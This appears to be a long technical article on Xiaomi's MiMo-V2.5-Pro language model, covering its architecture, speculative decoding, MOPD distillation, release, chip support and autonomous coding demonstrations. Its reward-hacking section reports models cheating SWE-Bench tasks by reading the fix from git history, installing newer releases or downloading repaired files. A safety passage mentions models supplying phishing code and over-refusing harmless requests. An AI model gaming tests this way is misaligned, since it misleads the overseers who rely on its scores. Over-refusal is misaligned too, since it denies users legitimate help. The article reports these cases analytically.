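With a window of 2,048 tokens, the sliding layers would store about 315 million numbers, or 0.3 GB per request. Memory is therefore not a strong reason to keep the window as small as 128 tokens for long texts, and the choice depends mainly on which size trains better.

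The vLLM project calculates that a DeepSeek-V4 cache for 1 million tokens takes up 9.62 GiB (10.3 GB) at two bytes per number. V2.5-Pro would need about 54 GB at the same precision, more than five times as much. Xiaomi's own comparison ranks V2.5-Pro second, behind DeepSeek, among models with over 500 billion parameters.

DeepSeek shrinks the cache by combining the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry before storing them, and in some layers it combines much larger groups. A small sliding window preserves the most recent tokens in full. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, goes further by sharing one cache among several layers and storing its main entries at half a byte per number.

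Xiaomi's approach is simpler, and its global layers keep a separate key and value for every token. That might help when an agent needs exact text from much earlier in its context, such as a variable name. The two companies' models differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their test scores to show whether it does.

### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

A smaller cache is quicker to read, but the processors still spend much of decode waiting for data. When serving more users at once, they can fetch the parameters once for the whole group, but they must still read a separate cache for each request.

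Multi-token prediction (MTP) uses the idle processors. Small added modules guess the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model*, from LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving program SGLang, points out that this adds calculation without increasing cache reads.

V2-Flash had one such module during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Predicting more than one token ahead also tends to improve the main model, which was the original reason for the technique. Later in training, Xiaomi copied the module twice and trained all three together, each learning to predict one step further ahead than the last. V2.5-Pro also has three modules.

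Xiaomi kept the modules light to keep guessing fast. Each uses a small dense network in place of the main model's experts, and sliding window attention keeps its cache small. In V2-Flash, each module has 330 million parameters, and the three together make up about 0.3% of the model. They can be this small because they start from the main model's internal results instead of processing the text from scratch.

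Suppose the model has written "The test", and for simplicity that every word is one token:

1. The three modules guess the next tokens in turn: "failed", "because", "of".
2. The main model processes all three guesses in one pass and works out what it would have written at each position: "failed", "because", "the".
3. The first two guesses match, so the server keeps them. The third does not, so the server replaces "of" with the main model's "the".

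One pass has produced three tokens. If all three guesses had been right, it would have produced four, because the same pass also supplies the token after them. If the first guess had been wrong, it would have produced only one, as in ordinary decode. The main model checks every guess, so wrong guesses waste time but do not make the text worse. When a model picks its tokens partly at random, the standard checking rule is slightly more complicated and preserves the main model's probabilities.

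The average number of tokens per pass is the acceptance length. If each guess has a probability $p$ of being right, provided that the ones before it were right, then the acceptance length is

$$L = 1 + p + p^2 + p^3$$

It can never exceed 4 with three modules. A probability of 0.77 gives 2.8 tokens per pass, and 0.93 gives 3.6.

### How much faster the model writes

The acceptance length depends on how predictable the text is. Xiaomi measured about 3.6 for V2-Flash when it was writing code for web pages, and less for difficult exam questions. It fitted a curve to the results from a range of tests:

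$$L = 4\,(1 - 0.58\,x^{0.58})$$

Here $x$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The curve gives 3.6 tokens per pass at a cross-entropy of 0.05 and 3.1 at 0.2. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.995. Code contains many stretches with only one sensible continuation, so the method suits a programming model well.

The gain in speed is smaller than the acceptance length because drafting and checking take time too. Xiaomi timed V2-Flash with inputs of 16,000 tokens and outputs of 1,000, handling between 32 and 128 requests at once on each machine. At 3.6 tokens per pass, the model wrote 2.33 to 2.56 times as fast as without the modules. The "2.6×" in Xiaomi's summary is the highest of the five results in that range, rounded. At 2.8 tokens per pass, the model wrote 1.82 to 1.99 times as fast. A pass with drafting therefore took roughly 1.4 to 1.55 times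 as long as an ordinary one.

Xiaomi claims that the modules triple V2.5-Pro's output speed, which looks optimistic given the V2-Flash timings. If a pass with drafting takes at least 1.4 times as long as usual, even perfect guessing, at four tokens per pass, would make the model only about 2.8 times as fast. To triple its speed at 3.6 tokens per pass, V2.5-Pro would have to complete a drafted pass in no more than 1.2 times the ordinary time. This is possible, since the modules may be a smaller part of the work in a larger model, but the model card describes no measurement behind the claim. A gain of 2 to 2.5 times is a safer estimate for code, and Xiaomi's servers fell short of that in the first 128 tokens of each answer until a later fix.

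LMSYS expects the largest gains on processors with spare computing power, such as Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's H20 has much less computing power, so checking too many guesses at once can use it up and slow the server down.

Xiaomi kept the attention design in V2.6-Pro but replaced the drafting modules. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), V2.6-Pro has the same 60 sliding-window layers, 10 global layers and 128-token window as V2.5-Pro. Its new drafting module has five layers and predicts seven tokens in a single step, while V2.5-Pro's three modules predict tokens one after another.

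## Training: 27 trillion tokens, specialist teachers and one student

Xiaomi has described V2.5-Pro's training only briefly, on its model card and release page. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* of January 2026 covers the older, smaller model in much more detail. V2.5-Pro went through the same three stages of post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, but Xiaomi has not confirmed that the data, the number of tasks or the settings were also the same.

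### Pre-training

Xiaomi trained V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens, starting with sequences of about 32,000 tokens. The base version accepts 256,000 tokens and the final model accepts 1 million, so Xiaomi made the extension to 1 million after pre-training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. That gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for V2.5-Pro, 2.8 times as many as for V2-Flash, which also trained on 27 trillion tokens.

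Xiaomi trained both models in FP8 mixed precision, which stores most numbers in eight bits to save memory and time but uses more bits for sensitive parts. In V2-Flash, for example, the router that picks experts uses 32 bits. The eight-bit format on V2.5-Pro's model card has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%.

| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2-Flash |
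|---|---|---|
| Training text | 27 trillion tokens | 27 trillion tokens |
| Starting sequence length | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Longest context, base model | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
| Longest context, final model | 1 million tokens | 256,000 tokens |
| Sources of the text | Not published | Web pages, books, academic papers, code, mathematics and science |
| Order of the text | Not published | 22 trillion tokens of general text, 4 trillion with more code, 1 trillion with more long documents |
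| Tasks for training agents | Not published | 120,000 code, 150,000 search, 50,000 general |

V2-Flash's code data included whole repositories, pull requests and commit histories, because Xiaomi wanted text whose distant parts depend on each other. About 5% of the data in the second period was synthetic reasoning. For the last trillion tokens, Xiaomi lengthened the sequences to 262,144 tokens and changed how the global layers encode position.

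V2.5-Pro was probably trained on somewhat different data from V2-Flash. Its base version scored 68.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, while V2-Flash's scored 73.2. A model more than three times as large should not do worse after the same training, and V2.5-Pro's base did better on graduate-level science questions (66.7 against 55.1) and competition mathematics (86.2 against 71.0). Xiaomi may also have changed how it runs the MMLU-Pro test.

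### Fine-tuning and specialist teachers

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to requests. For V2-Flash, Xiaomi used millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work, with responses written by its own specialised models. Xiaomi tracked how many parameters had a gradient of zero, meaning the training examples gave no reason to change them. It treated a rising count as a sign that work was becoming unevenly divided among the experts, and a falling count as a sign of overfitting.

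Xiaomi then trains copies of the fine-tuned model separately with reinforcement learning to make specialist teachers. For V2.5-Pro, Xiaomi names mathematics, safety and tool use among the domains. The list for V2-Flash also includes coding, search and general reasoning. In mathematics and coding, programs and a language model check each answer against a known solution. For helpfulness and safety, a language model grades each answer against a written rubric.

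In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that Xiaomi cites, the model attempts each task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually scaled by the spread of the rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so before scaling, a pass gets +0.75 and a failure gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including any mistakes that the model later corrected.

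### 120,000 programming tasks

Most of V2-Flash's programming tasks came from GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes. The model worked in an isolated copy of the project, where it read files, edited them and ran commands. When it finished, unit tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly) determined the reward. Xiaomi set up these copies automatically, which worked for 70% of the projects it tried across eight programming languages. Its cluster could run more than 10,000 copies at once.

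The harness had only three tools: one to run shell commands, one to replace text in a file and one to finish. Its instructions prescribed no workflow, so the model had to develop its own. Xiaomi made about 30,000 further tasks by turning technical questions from Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange into terminal exercises with test cases.

Unit tests cannot check whether a web page looks good, so Xiaomi recorded videos of the finished pages and had a vision model score them. For search, it built questions from chains of linked facts, and longer chains made the questions harder.

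V2-Flash's scores on two SWE-bench tests improved considerably as it trained on about 120,000 environments. Its mathematics and general reasoning improved too. Xiaomi attributes V2.5-Pro's better coding to a further increase in post-training compute but gives no figures.

### How the teachers train one student

Xiaomi wants a single model with all these skills, so the last stage is Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD). The student starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model, and the teachers no longer change. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, Xiaomi's later paper on the method, describe each training step as follows:

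1. The student writes a response to a task and records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The software sends the response to the teacher for that domain.
3. The teacher processes the whole response in one pass, which yields the probability it would have given to each of the same tokens.
4. The training program compares the two probabilities and adjusts the student.

For token $y_t$, the advantage is

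$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)} + \alpha\,\hat A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Each $\pi$ is the probability of that token given the task and the text so far. $\hat A_{\text{outcome}}$ is the advantage from ordinary reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. Training makes the token more likely if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

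Suppose the student is repairing a Python program and writes "except", a token it gave a probability of 0.50. The coding teacher gives it 0.10, so the first term is log(0.10 / 0.50) = −1.61. The finished repair passes its tests, for an outcome advantage of 0.75. Xiaomi has not published α, but if it is 0.4, the second term is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 and the total is −1.31. The student becomes less likely to write "except" at that point, even though the repair worked. If the student gave a later token 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.90, the total is 0.41 + 0.30 = 0.71, and that token becomes more likely.

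The teacher's term thus gives the student separate feedback on every token. On average, it pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities and is zero once they match. The outcome term can take the student beyond matching the teacher by rewarding a correct solution to which the teacher assigns a low probability.

If the student learned from the teachers' responses instead, it would get no practice in situations that its own mistakes create. That practice matters in long agent tasks, where one early mistake can change everything that follows.

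The teachers add little running time because they only run prefill, and do so while the student generates other responses. Ma and colleagues also limit the advantage to between −5 and 5 by default, so that no single token has too much influence.

### Where the student matched its teachers

The evidence from a full-sized MiMo model is on V2-Flash. Most of these scores come from its technical report, but the IFBench row comes from Ma and colleagues.

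| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
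| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student equalled or beat its teachers in mathematics. In software repair, it closed seven-eighths of the gap and finished 0.8 points short, a difference of four problems out of 500.

On BrowseComp, the student closed less than a third of the gap. The BrowseComp teacher had learned from worked examples rather than reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's report on the next generation, says that in long tasks, such teachers' examples may not cover the situations a student reaches after making several mistakes. This could explain the BrowseComp result.

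The student did worse on the creative writing test after MOPD than before. Xiaomi had no specialist for that test, so it used an earlier version of the student as the teacher. Training on other subjects may have weakened the student's creative writing.

None of the 12 tests in Xiaomi's full table measures safety, so it is unclear how much the student learned from its safety teacher in either V2-Flash or V2.5-Pro.

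### Is MOPD better than simpler methods?

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of combining skills on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from Alibaba. They trained teacher models in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On their scale, 0 is the student's performance before this training and 1 is the teachers' performance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.937 |
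| Reinforcement learning on all three domains together | 0.882 |
| Adding the teachers' parameter changes together | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on text the teachers wrote | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the teachers' parameters | 0.328 |

MOPD's lead over joint training is modest. The model trained with MOPD solved 50.4% of the SWE-Bench Verified problems and the jointly trained model solved 48.8%, a difference of eight problems in a single run. The jointly trained model did slightly better on one of the two mathematics tests.

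MOPD also needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain to reach its plateau in instruction following and software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000. But the teachers had already used 150,000 to 175,000 each, so MOPD did not reduce total computation. Its practical advantage is that separate groups can train teachers at the same time, and a failed run delays only one teacher. This would suit Xiaomi's fast release schedule.

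The teachers also need to be closely related to the student, so Xiaomi cannot simply use the strongest available model. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics teacher with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student scored 51.6 on AIME 2026, down from 65.3 with the original teacher and below the 54.5 it scored before any of this training.

Results from other groups are mixed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which well-tuned fine-tuning on the teachers' text matched MOPD, and merging parameters gave most of the gains. *Open-MOPD* (2026) describes experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model in which the student fell much further short of its teachers in some domains than in others, even when every task went to the right teacher. Domains with longer responses had more influence on training. Xiaomi's published formula averages over the tokens in each response,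 which should reduce this problem.

Other developers have nonetheless adopted the method. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it, and NVIDIA's *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)* documents a version in the company's training software. Their adoption shows that MOPD is practical for large models, but not that it beats a well-tuned alternative.

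### Reward hacking

A model can sometimes earn its reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In an appendix to the V2-Flash report, Xiaomi describes a flaw in the official SWE-Bench environments that allowed this. Each environment contains a project as it was before a bug was fixed, but the later Git history, including the fix, was still on the disk. A model could run `git log --all`, find the fix and copy it.

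Xiaomi observed this behaviour when it trained Qwen3-32B in the flawed environments. It counted such commands in the transcripts, which measures attempts to cheat rather than successes. For V2-Flash, it switched to the corrected SWE-Bench environments and applied the same correction to its own training tasks. It reports that repeated checks found no reward hacking in the model.

Deleting the later history blocks only one way of finding the existing fix. In *MiMo-V2.6*, published in October 2026, Xiaomi writes that early experiments showed "a tendency toward reward hacking in MiMo". In one example, a model was given the task of repairing the testing program pytest, and it installed a newer release and read the corrected code. In others, the model downloaded the repaired file from GitHub or looked up the original discussion of the bug. Xiaomi then restricted network access and built an agent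 to search for exploits. The agent found many that the existing clean-up had missed.

Xiaomi does not say which MiMo version it used in those early experiments, and it has published no similar audit of V2.5-Pro. It may therefore have trained V2.5-Pro in environments where some of these routes were still open. If the model learned to use them, its scores on tests built from public software could overstate its ability to repair code, unless the tests blocked access to the answers.

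### GraphWalks and the million-token window

V2-Pro already accepted 1 million tokens, but it could not reason over that much text. Xiaomi tested this ability with GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark that fills the input with a long list of one-way links between randomly named items. *TrajLong* (2026), a paper on long-context training, uses GraphWalks to test dependency tracing at lengths up to 256,000 tokens, while Xiaomi used it at up to 1 million.

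The benchmark has two subtasks. In the parents subtask, the model must list every item that links directly to a given item. In the breadth-first search subtask, it must list every item exactly a given number of steps from a starting item. If A links to B and C, and B links to D, then D is two steps from A. The model must find A's links first, because they determine which links to look for next.

| Length of input | Model | Breadth-first search | Parents |
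|---|---|---|---|
| 512,000 tokens | V2.5-Pro | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 1 million tokens | V2.5-Pro | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 1 million tokens | V2-Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores measure how closely the model's list matches the correct one, with both missing and wrong items lowering the score. If the correct list has ten items and the model gives eight, six of them correct, it scores 0.67. V2-Pro's 0.00 on both subtasks means it found practically nothing or failed to give a usable answer. V2.5-Pro is much better, but at full length its answers are still incomplete or wrong much of the time, especially when it has to follow several links in a row.

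The improvement probably came mostly from training, since the two models are about the same size and use the same kind of attention. Xiaomi gave V2-Pro's ratio of sliding to global layers as 7:1, while V2.5-Pro's is 6:1. In a 70-layer model, those ratios differ by about one global layer, which seems too small a change to explain a rise from 0.00 to 0.62. The layout may not have changed, since most of the gaps between global layers in V2.5-Pro contain seven sliding layers.

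V2-Pro's scores fell rapidly beyond 128,000 tokens, as they would if it had too little training on longer inputs. Xiaomi says it extended the smaller MiMo-V2.5's context in steps to 1 million tokens during fine-tuning and agent training, before the final reinforcement learning and MOPD. It may have done the same for V2.5-Pro.

V2.6-Pro shows how much training alone can change a model of this design. It has the same layer arrangement as V2.5-Pro and also started with 27 trillion tokens of text, so Xiaomi may have reused the earlier model's pre-training. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 and V2.6-Pro scored 71.9. V2.6-Pro had already reached 58.4 before its large reinforcement-learning run, so better training before that run probably accounts for most of the difference.

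However, DeepSWE is a coding test, and Xiaomi has not published an experiment that varies only the long-context training. It also has not said whether V2-Pro and V2.5-Pro share a base model, so the GraphWalks gain could come from pre-training, the context extension or the later agent training.

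## April 2026: the release, its license and the chips that could run it

Xiaomi opened V2.5-Pro to public testing on 23 April 2026, promised to release the weights soon, and published them on 28 April. Xiaomi wrote that day that the models had become more capable and more stable during the test. The downloadable version may therefore differ slightly from the one the first testers used, but Xiaomi has not described what changed.

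### The files and the license

Xiaomi published the final and base weights, the tokenizer and the model cards, and worked with the makers of SGLang and vLLM on the code for running the models. The stable version of vLLM could not yet run V2.5-Pro, so vLLM's setup guide directed users to a special build.

The base version is mainly useful to researchers and companies that want to do their own post-training. It has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The MIT license lets these users keep their changes private and does not restrict acceptable use.

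Xiaomi did not release the training code or the training data, and it published no technical report on V2.5-Pro. Its suggested citation for the model links to the download page.

### Safety tests

Xiaomi lists safety among the subjects of V2.5-Pro's specialist teachers, but its published results cover only knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, agent work and long texts. Neither Xiaomi nor any outside group appears to have published a safety test of V2.5-Pro since the release.

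The nearest thing to a safety report on V2.5-Pro is Xiaomi's *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report*, which dates from 2025 and covers an earlier model, apparently V2-Flash. Xiaomi tested MiMo and two unnamed competitors on 500 scenarios involving subjects such as self-harm, fraud and criminal planning. MiMo's violation rate was 15.2%, the lowest of the three, and the highest was 25.5%. In one scenario, the user asked how an attacker might turn an anti-phishing browser extension into a phishing tool, and every model supplied usable attack code. MiMo also obstructed legitimate users more than its competitors did, for example by refusing harmless requests or lecturing.

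This is weak evidence even about the older model. Xiaomi ran the test itself, and its account is inconsistent about whether it compared three models or four. The examples it describes are requests for text or code, but V2.5-Pro can also run commands and change files.

Another reason to test the final model is that a safety skill could weaken during MOPD, Xiaomi's last training stage, as V2-Flash's creative writing did. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a developer checklist that includes repeating safety tests after distillation.

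Anyone with enough hardware can also fine-tune V2.5-Pro to stop refusing requests, and Xiaomi cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that risk assessments of open-weight models include versions deliberately fine-tuned for harm.

### Who can run a terabyte of weights

V2.5-Pro's terabyte of weights barely fits in the combined 1,128 GB of memory on the eight Nvidia H200 processors in vLLM's guide. Under the guide's settings, vLLM can use 95% of that memory, which leaves at most about 50 GB for KV caches after the weights are loaded. If each number in the cache takes two bytes, that is enough for nine coding sessions of 100,000 tokens each, but not quite enough for one text of a million tokens.

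Xiaomi's example uses 16 processors in two groups of eight. Each group has a full copy of the attention layers and handles its own requests. The experts are too large to duplicate, so the 16 processors divide them, each holding 24 of the 384 experts in every layer.

Xiaomi does not name the processor, but the example uses FlashAttention-3 and DeepEP, both written for Nvidia hardware. With Xiaomi's memory settings, 16 H200s would have about 540 GB left for caches, enough for about 100 sessions of 100,000 tokens. That is more than ten times the cache space eight H200s would have.

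Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 500 GB, far more than a desktop computer's graphics card can hold. They are therefore directly useful mainly to cloud companies, large firms with their own data centres and well-equipped research groups.

Everyone else has to buy access, which Doubleword and Zyphra offered as well as Xiaomi. In a post archived on Backlist, Zyphra advertises V2.5-Pro on AMD's MI355X processors at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, the same as Xiaomi's launch price for shorter inputs. Vultr, which rents out servers, published instructions for running the model on Nvidia processors. On 27 July, Dell Enterprise Hub (2026) added a version for customers to run on their own servers, each with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s. Alibaba Cloud also lists V2.5-Pro, but Xiaomi runs the model behind that listing.

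### Seven chip makers on the first day

Xiaomi gave a partial list of seven chip makers, five of them Chinese, that had adapted their hardware and software to V2.5-Pro by release day. The industry calls this day-zero support.

| Chip maker | Chip | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba T-Head | Zhenwu 810E | Its own, not named |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Trainium2 | Neuron SDK and vLLM |
| AMD | Instinct MI355X | ROCm, with SGLang or AMD's ATOM |
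| Baidu Kunlun | Not named | Not named |
| Enflame | L600 | TopsRider |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Not named | Its own, not named |
| MetaX | Xiyun C series | MXMACA |

Xiaomi claims high speed or good performance for several of the chips but gives no measurements. The chip makers probably received the model, or at least its design, before the public did. They could also build on earlier work, since V2.5-Pro uses the same kind of attention as V2-Flash.

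AMD (2026) published the most detail. Its setup uses eight MI355X processors with 288 GB of memory each, about twice the total memory of eight H200s. AMD lists the commands for starting the model and running the GSM8K mathematics test, but gives neither a score nor a speed.

AMD's SGLang command could run the model on the first day, but not economically, because it switched off the reuse of cached text between requests. Every step of a coding agent would therefore be a cache miss. The command for ATOM, AMD's own serving program, does not include that setting.

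### What MetaX had to adapt

MetaX is a Chinese maker of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. It sold 33,600 C-series GPUs in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026). TMTPost's *China GPU Maker Metax Shares Surge 700% on Debut* reports that the series handles both training and inference (running a finished model). The series includes the C500, from 2023, and the C600, released in October 2025. In June 2026, MetaX said volume sales of the C600 had begun, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

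Most software for running language models targets CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. MetaX has a similar platform called MACA, or MXMACA, and the vLLM-MetaX plug-in connects it to vLLM. Even with such a platform, V2.5-Pro needs kernels suited to the model, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip.

Attention is the most unusual part. V2.5-Pro's keys have 192 numbers and its values 128, while many attention kernels assume they are the same length. The sliding-window layers also need a kernel that limits attention to 128 tokens and includes the attention sink. Xiaomi says MetaX supports everything from Triton, a language for writing kernels that can run on different makers' chips, down to the instructions of its own GPUs. MetaX could therefore probably adapt existing kernels instead of writing them all from scratch.

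MetaX has not published how it did this, but Baidu has described the same job for V2-Flash on its Kunlun P800 chip. According to Baidu Intelligent Cloud's *How vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Enabled Two‑Day Adaptation of MiMo Flash V2*, its engineers did the following in two days:

1. They changed how the software loads the weights, so that keys and values could have different sizes.
2. They added the attention sink to an existing sliding-window kernel.
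3. They compared the results of each layer on the P800 with those on a GPU, to find where the numbers diverged.
4. They timed each operation to find the slow ones.

Baidu reports that the P800 then matched the GPU's accuracy, though the published account has no test scores. The engineers also prepared the new kernel for multi-token prediction but could not use it yet because of problems in vLLM.

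The weights' eight-bit FP8 format is another obstacle, because some chips or their software can't calculate in it. In a June 2026 log on GitLink, a developer working with C500s reports that MetaX's software rejected the FP8 version of a Qwen model as unsupported. If the same was true of V2.5-Pro in April, MetaX would have had to convert the weights for that chip. Converting them to BF16, a 16-bit format, is simple but doubles their size to about 2 TB. Converting them to eight-bit integers (INT8) keeps the size at 1 TB but rounds the numbers differently.

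If the largest weight in a group is 0.254, INT8 divides the range from 0 to 0.254 into 127 equal steps of 0.002, so a weight of 0.0005 becomes zero. FP8 has finer steps near zero and would store that weight as about 0.000496, but INT8 is more precise for large weights. Converting the weights to INT8 can therefore work well, but someone has to test the converted model. vLLM-Kunlun's *Quantization Guide* lists INT8 among the formats available on Baidu's chips.

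The C500's limited memory makes the weight format more important. EvoKernel's *沐曦 曦云 C500*, an unofficial specification sheet, lists 64 GB per chip. Sixteen C500s would hold 1,024 GB, almost exactly the size of the weights at one byte per parameter, leaving no useful space for caches. In BF16, which uses two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need 32 C500s.

Spreading the experts over that many chips requires fast links between them. At each of the 69 expert layers, the software sends a token's 6,144 numbers to the chips that hold its eight experts and then collects the results. At two bytes per number, these transfers total up to 14 MB per token, or 1.4 TB for an input of 100,000 tokens. DeepEP handles them in Xiaomi's example, and a different chip needs its own equivalent.

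### What MetaX announced

On 28 April, MetaX announced that it had completed a "Day Zero ultra-fast adaptation" and that V2.5-Pro ran smoothly on its C-series GPUs. Global Times' *Chinese LLM firms embrace domestic chips, speeding up AI growth* quotes the company as calling this a significant step for Chinese chips and models. Enflame made a similar announcement the same day.

MetaX did not say which C-series chip it used, how many it needed or which number format it chose. It does not appear to have published speed or accuracy figures for V2.5-Pro. Xiaomi adds only that MetaX's software gives "better performance", without giving a baseline.

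vLLM-MetaX's *Supported Models*, the plug-in's public list of tested models, contained no MiMo model in July 2026. But the list also omits StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which Global Times says MetaX had adapted, so it may simply be out of date. MetaX probably did get V2.5-Pro to run. Whether a customer could run it at a competitive speed and cost is unknown.

A set of patches on GitCode lets the smaller MiMo-V2.5 run on Ascend processors from Huawei, which was not on Xiaomi's list. The patches' developers recommend converting the weights from FP8 to BF16 first. They measured 88.3 tokens per second with two guessed tokens per pass, 77% more than without guessing. They warn that one wrong setting for how the weights are divided produces gibberish. These results don't show how fast the much larger V2.5-Pro would run on a MetaX chip.

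### Export controls and the question of training

US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, to China, so a Chinese company that builds its service on Nvidia processors cannot be sure of buying more. If V2.5-Pro also runs on several Chinese chips, its users have an alternative, and Chinese chip makers have a strong model to attract customers. DeepSeek had similarly released V4 with support for Huawei's Ascend processors four days earlier.

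Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, also quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a technology industry alliance, as saying the recent adaptations showed that China could now train its leading models entirely on Chinese chips. Day-zero support does not show this, because it only requires a chip to run a finished model. Training also requires computing and storing corrections to a trillion parameters and keeping thousands of processors working together for weeks. A Korean column in OhmyNews, *딥시크가 키운 천재 소녀가 딥시크를 이겼다*, makes the same distinction and describes Nvidia as still dominant in training.

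Neither the release notice nor the model card identifies the chips that Xiaomi used to train V2.5-Pro or those that ran most of its API service. Xiaomi's example setup uses Nvidia software, which suggests that Nvidia was at least one of the company's main platforms for running the model.

### The 100 trillion tokens

On the day it released the weights, Xiaomi began giving away 100 trillion tokens of use on its own servers. Developers anywhere could apply by describing what they wanted to do, and Xiaomi decided how much each would get. The largest grant was a Max-tier Token Plan, which was worth 659 yuan and included 1.6 billion credits. V2.5-Pro used two credits per token at the time, so this was enough for 800 million tokens, or 1.6 billion with the smaller V2.5.

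Xiaomi did not publish the number of recipients. If everyone had received the largest grant, 100 trillion tokens would have covered 62,500 people at one credit per token, or 125,000 at two credits. At the plan's list price, those grants would have been worth 41 million or 82 million yuan (about $6 million or $12 million). Even the larger figure is only about half a percent of the 16 billion yuan Xiaomi had budgeted for AI in 2026, so the grants were a cheap way to introduce developers to the models.

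The giveaway was part of a programme called MiMo Orbit, which also offered makers of agent software temporary free access to the models for their users. Xiaomi had already worked with OpenCode, Hermes Agent and KiloCode to make the models run well in their software.

Xiaomi had planned to continue the giveaway until midnight on 28 May, but reported that it had granted all 100 trillion tokens by 16:08 Beijing time on 26 May, about 32 hours early. Recipients may have used much less than they were granted. When the new prices took effect on 27 May, Xiaomi refilled the quota of everyone whose plan was still valid, including people who had got their plan free. A separate offer for members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source projects, remained open.

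## The long autonomous runs: a compiler, a video editor and a circuit

Xiaomi launched V2.5-Pro with demonstrations of three long tasks that the model had carried out largely by itself. The model wrote a compiler and a video editor, and designed a circuit that holds a voltage steady. Xiaomi says tasks like these would take human experts days or weeks.

| | Compiler | Video editor | Voltage regulator |
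|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 4.3 hours | 11.5 hours | About 1 hour |
| Tool calls | 672 | 1,868 | Not published |
| Average time per call | 23 seconds | 22 seconds | – |
| Published result | Passed all 233 hidden tests | 8,192 lines of code and a demonstration video | Met six specifications in simulation |

### What a compiler does

A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can run. Xiaomi took the task from a Peking University course in which students write a compiler for SysY, a simplified version of the C programming language. V2.5-Pro had to write one from scratch in Rust, another programming language.

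For the SysY statement `return 1 + 2 * 3;`, the compiler goes through these stages:

1. The lexer splits the text into its smallest meaningful pieces, such as `return`, `1` and `+`.
2. The parser arranges the pieces in a tree. The multiplication goes below the addition because it has to happen first.
3. The compiler turns the tree into Koopa IR, an intermediate language made for the course. It has simple steps, such as multiplying 2 by 3, adding 1 and returning the result.
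4. The back end turns those steps into assembly code for RISC-V processors and decides where to keep each value.
5. Optimisation makes the finished program run faster without changing its results.

Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so an error in the Koopa IR usually causes another in the assembly code. It therefore makes sense to get the Koopa IR right first.

### The compiler run

V2.5-Pro began with a rough version of the whole pipeline. The first version that compiled passed 137 of the 233 tests (59%). The model then worked on one layer at a time until the compiler passed all 110 Koopa IR tests, all 103 RISC-V tests and all 20 performance tests.

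At turn 512, the model reorganised its code and broke two RISC-V tests, which apparently came from the last of the course's nine steps. It found the cause, fixed it and continued. If each turn was one tool call, this happened about 3.3 hours into the run, with 160 calls left.

Xiaomi presents the order of work and the recovery as signs of planning and self-correction, which a final score would not show. The test counts support part of this. The first version passed 137 tests, of which at most 110 were Koopa tests, so at least 27 passes came from the later stages and some of the back end already worked.

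The model also doesn't seem to have simply followed the course's tutorial. According to csdiy.wiki's *PKU Compiler Principles Practice*, the tutorial starts with a compiler for a very simple program and adds control flow, function calls and arrays step by step. V2.5-Pro worked layer by layer instead. It may have planned this itself or learned the layout from finished compilers in its training data.

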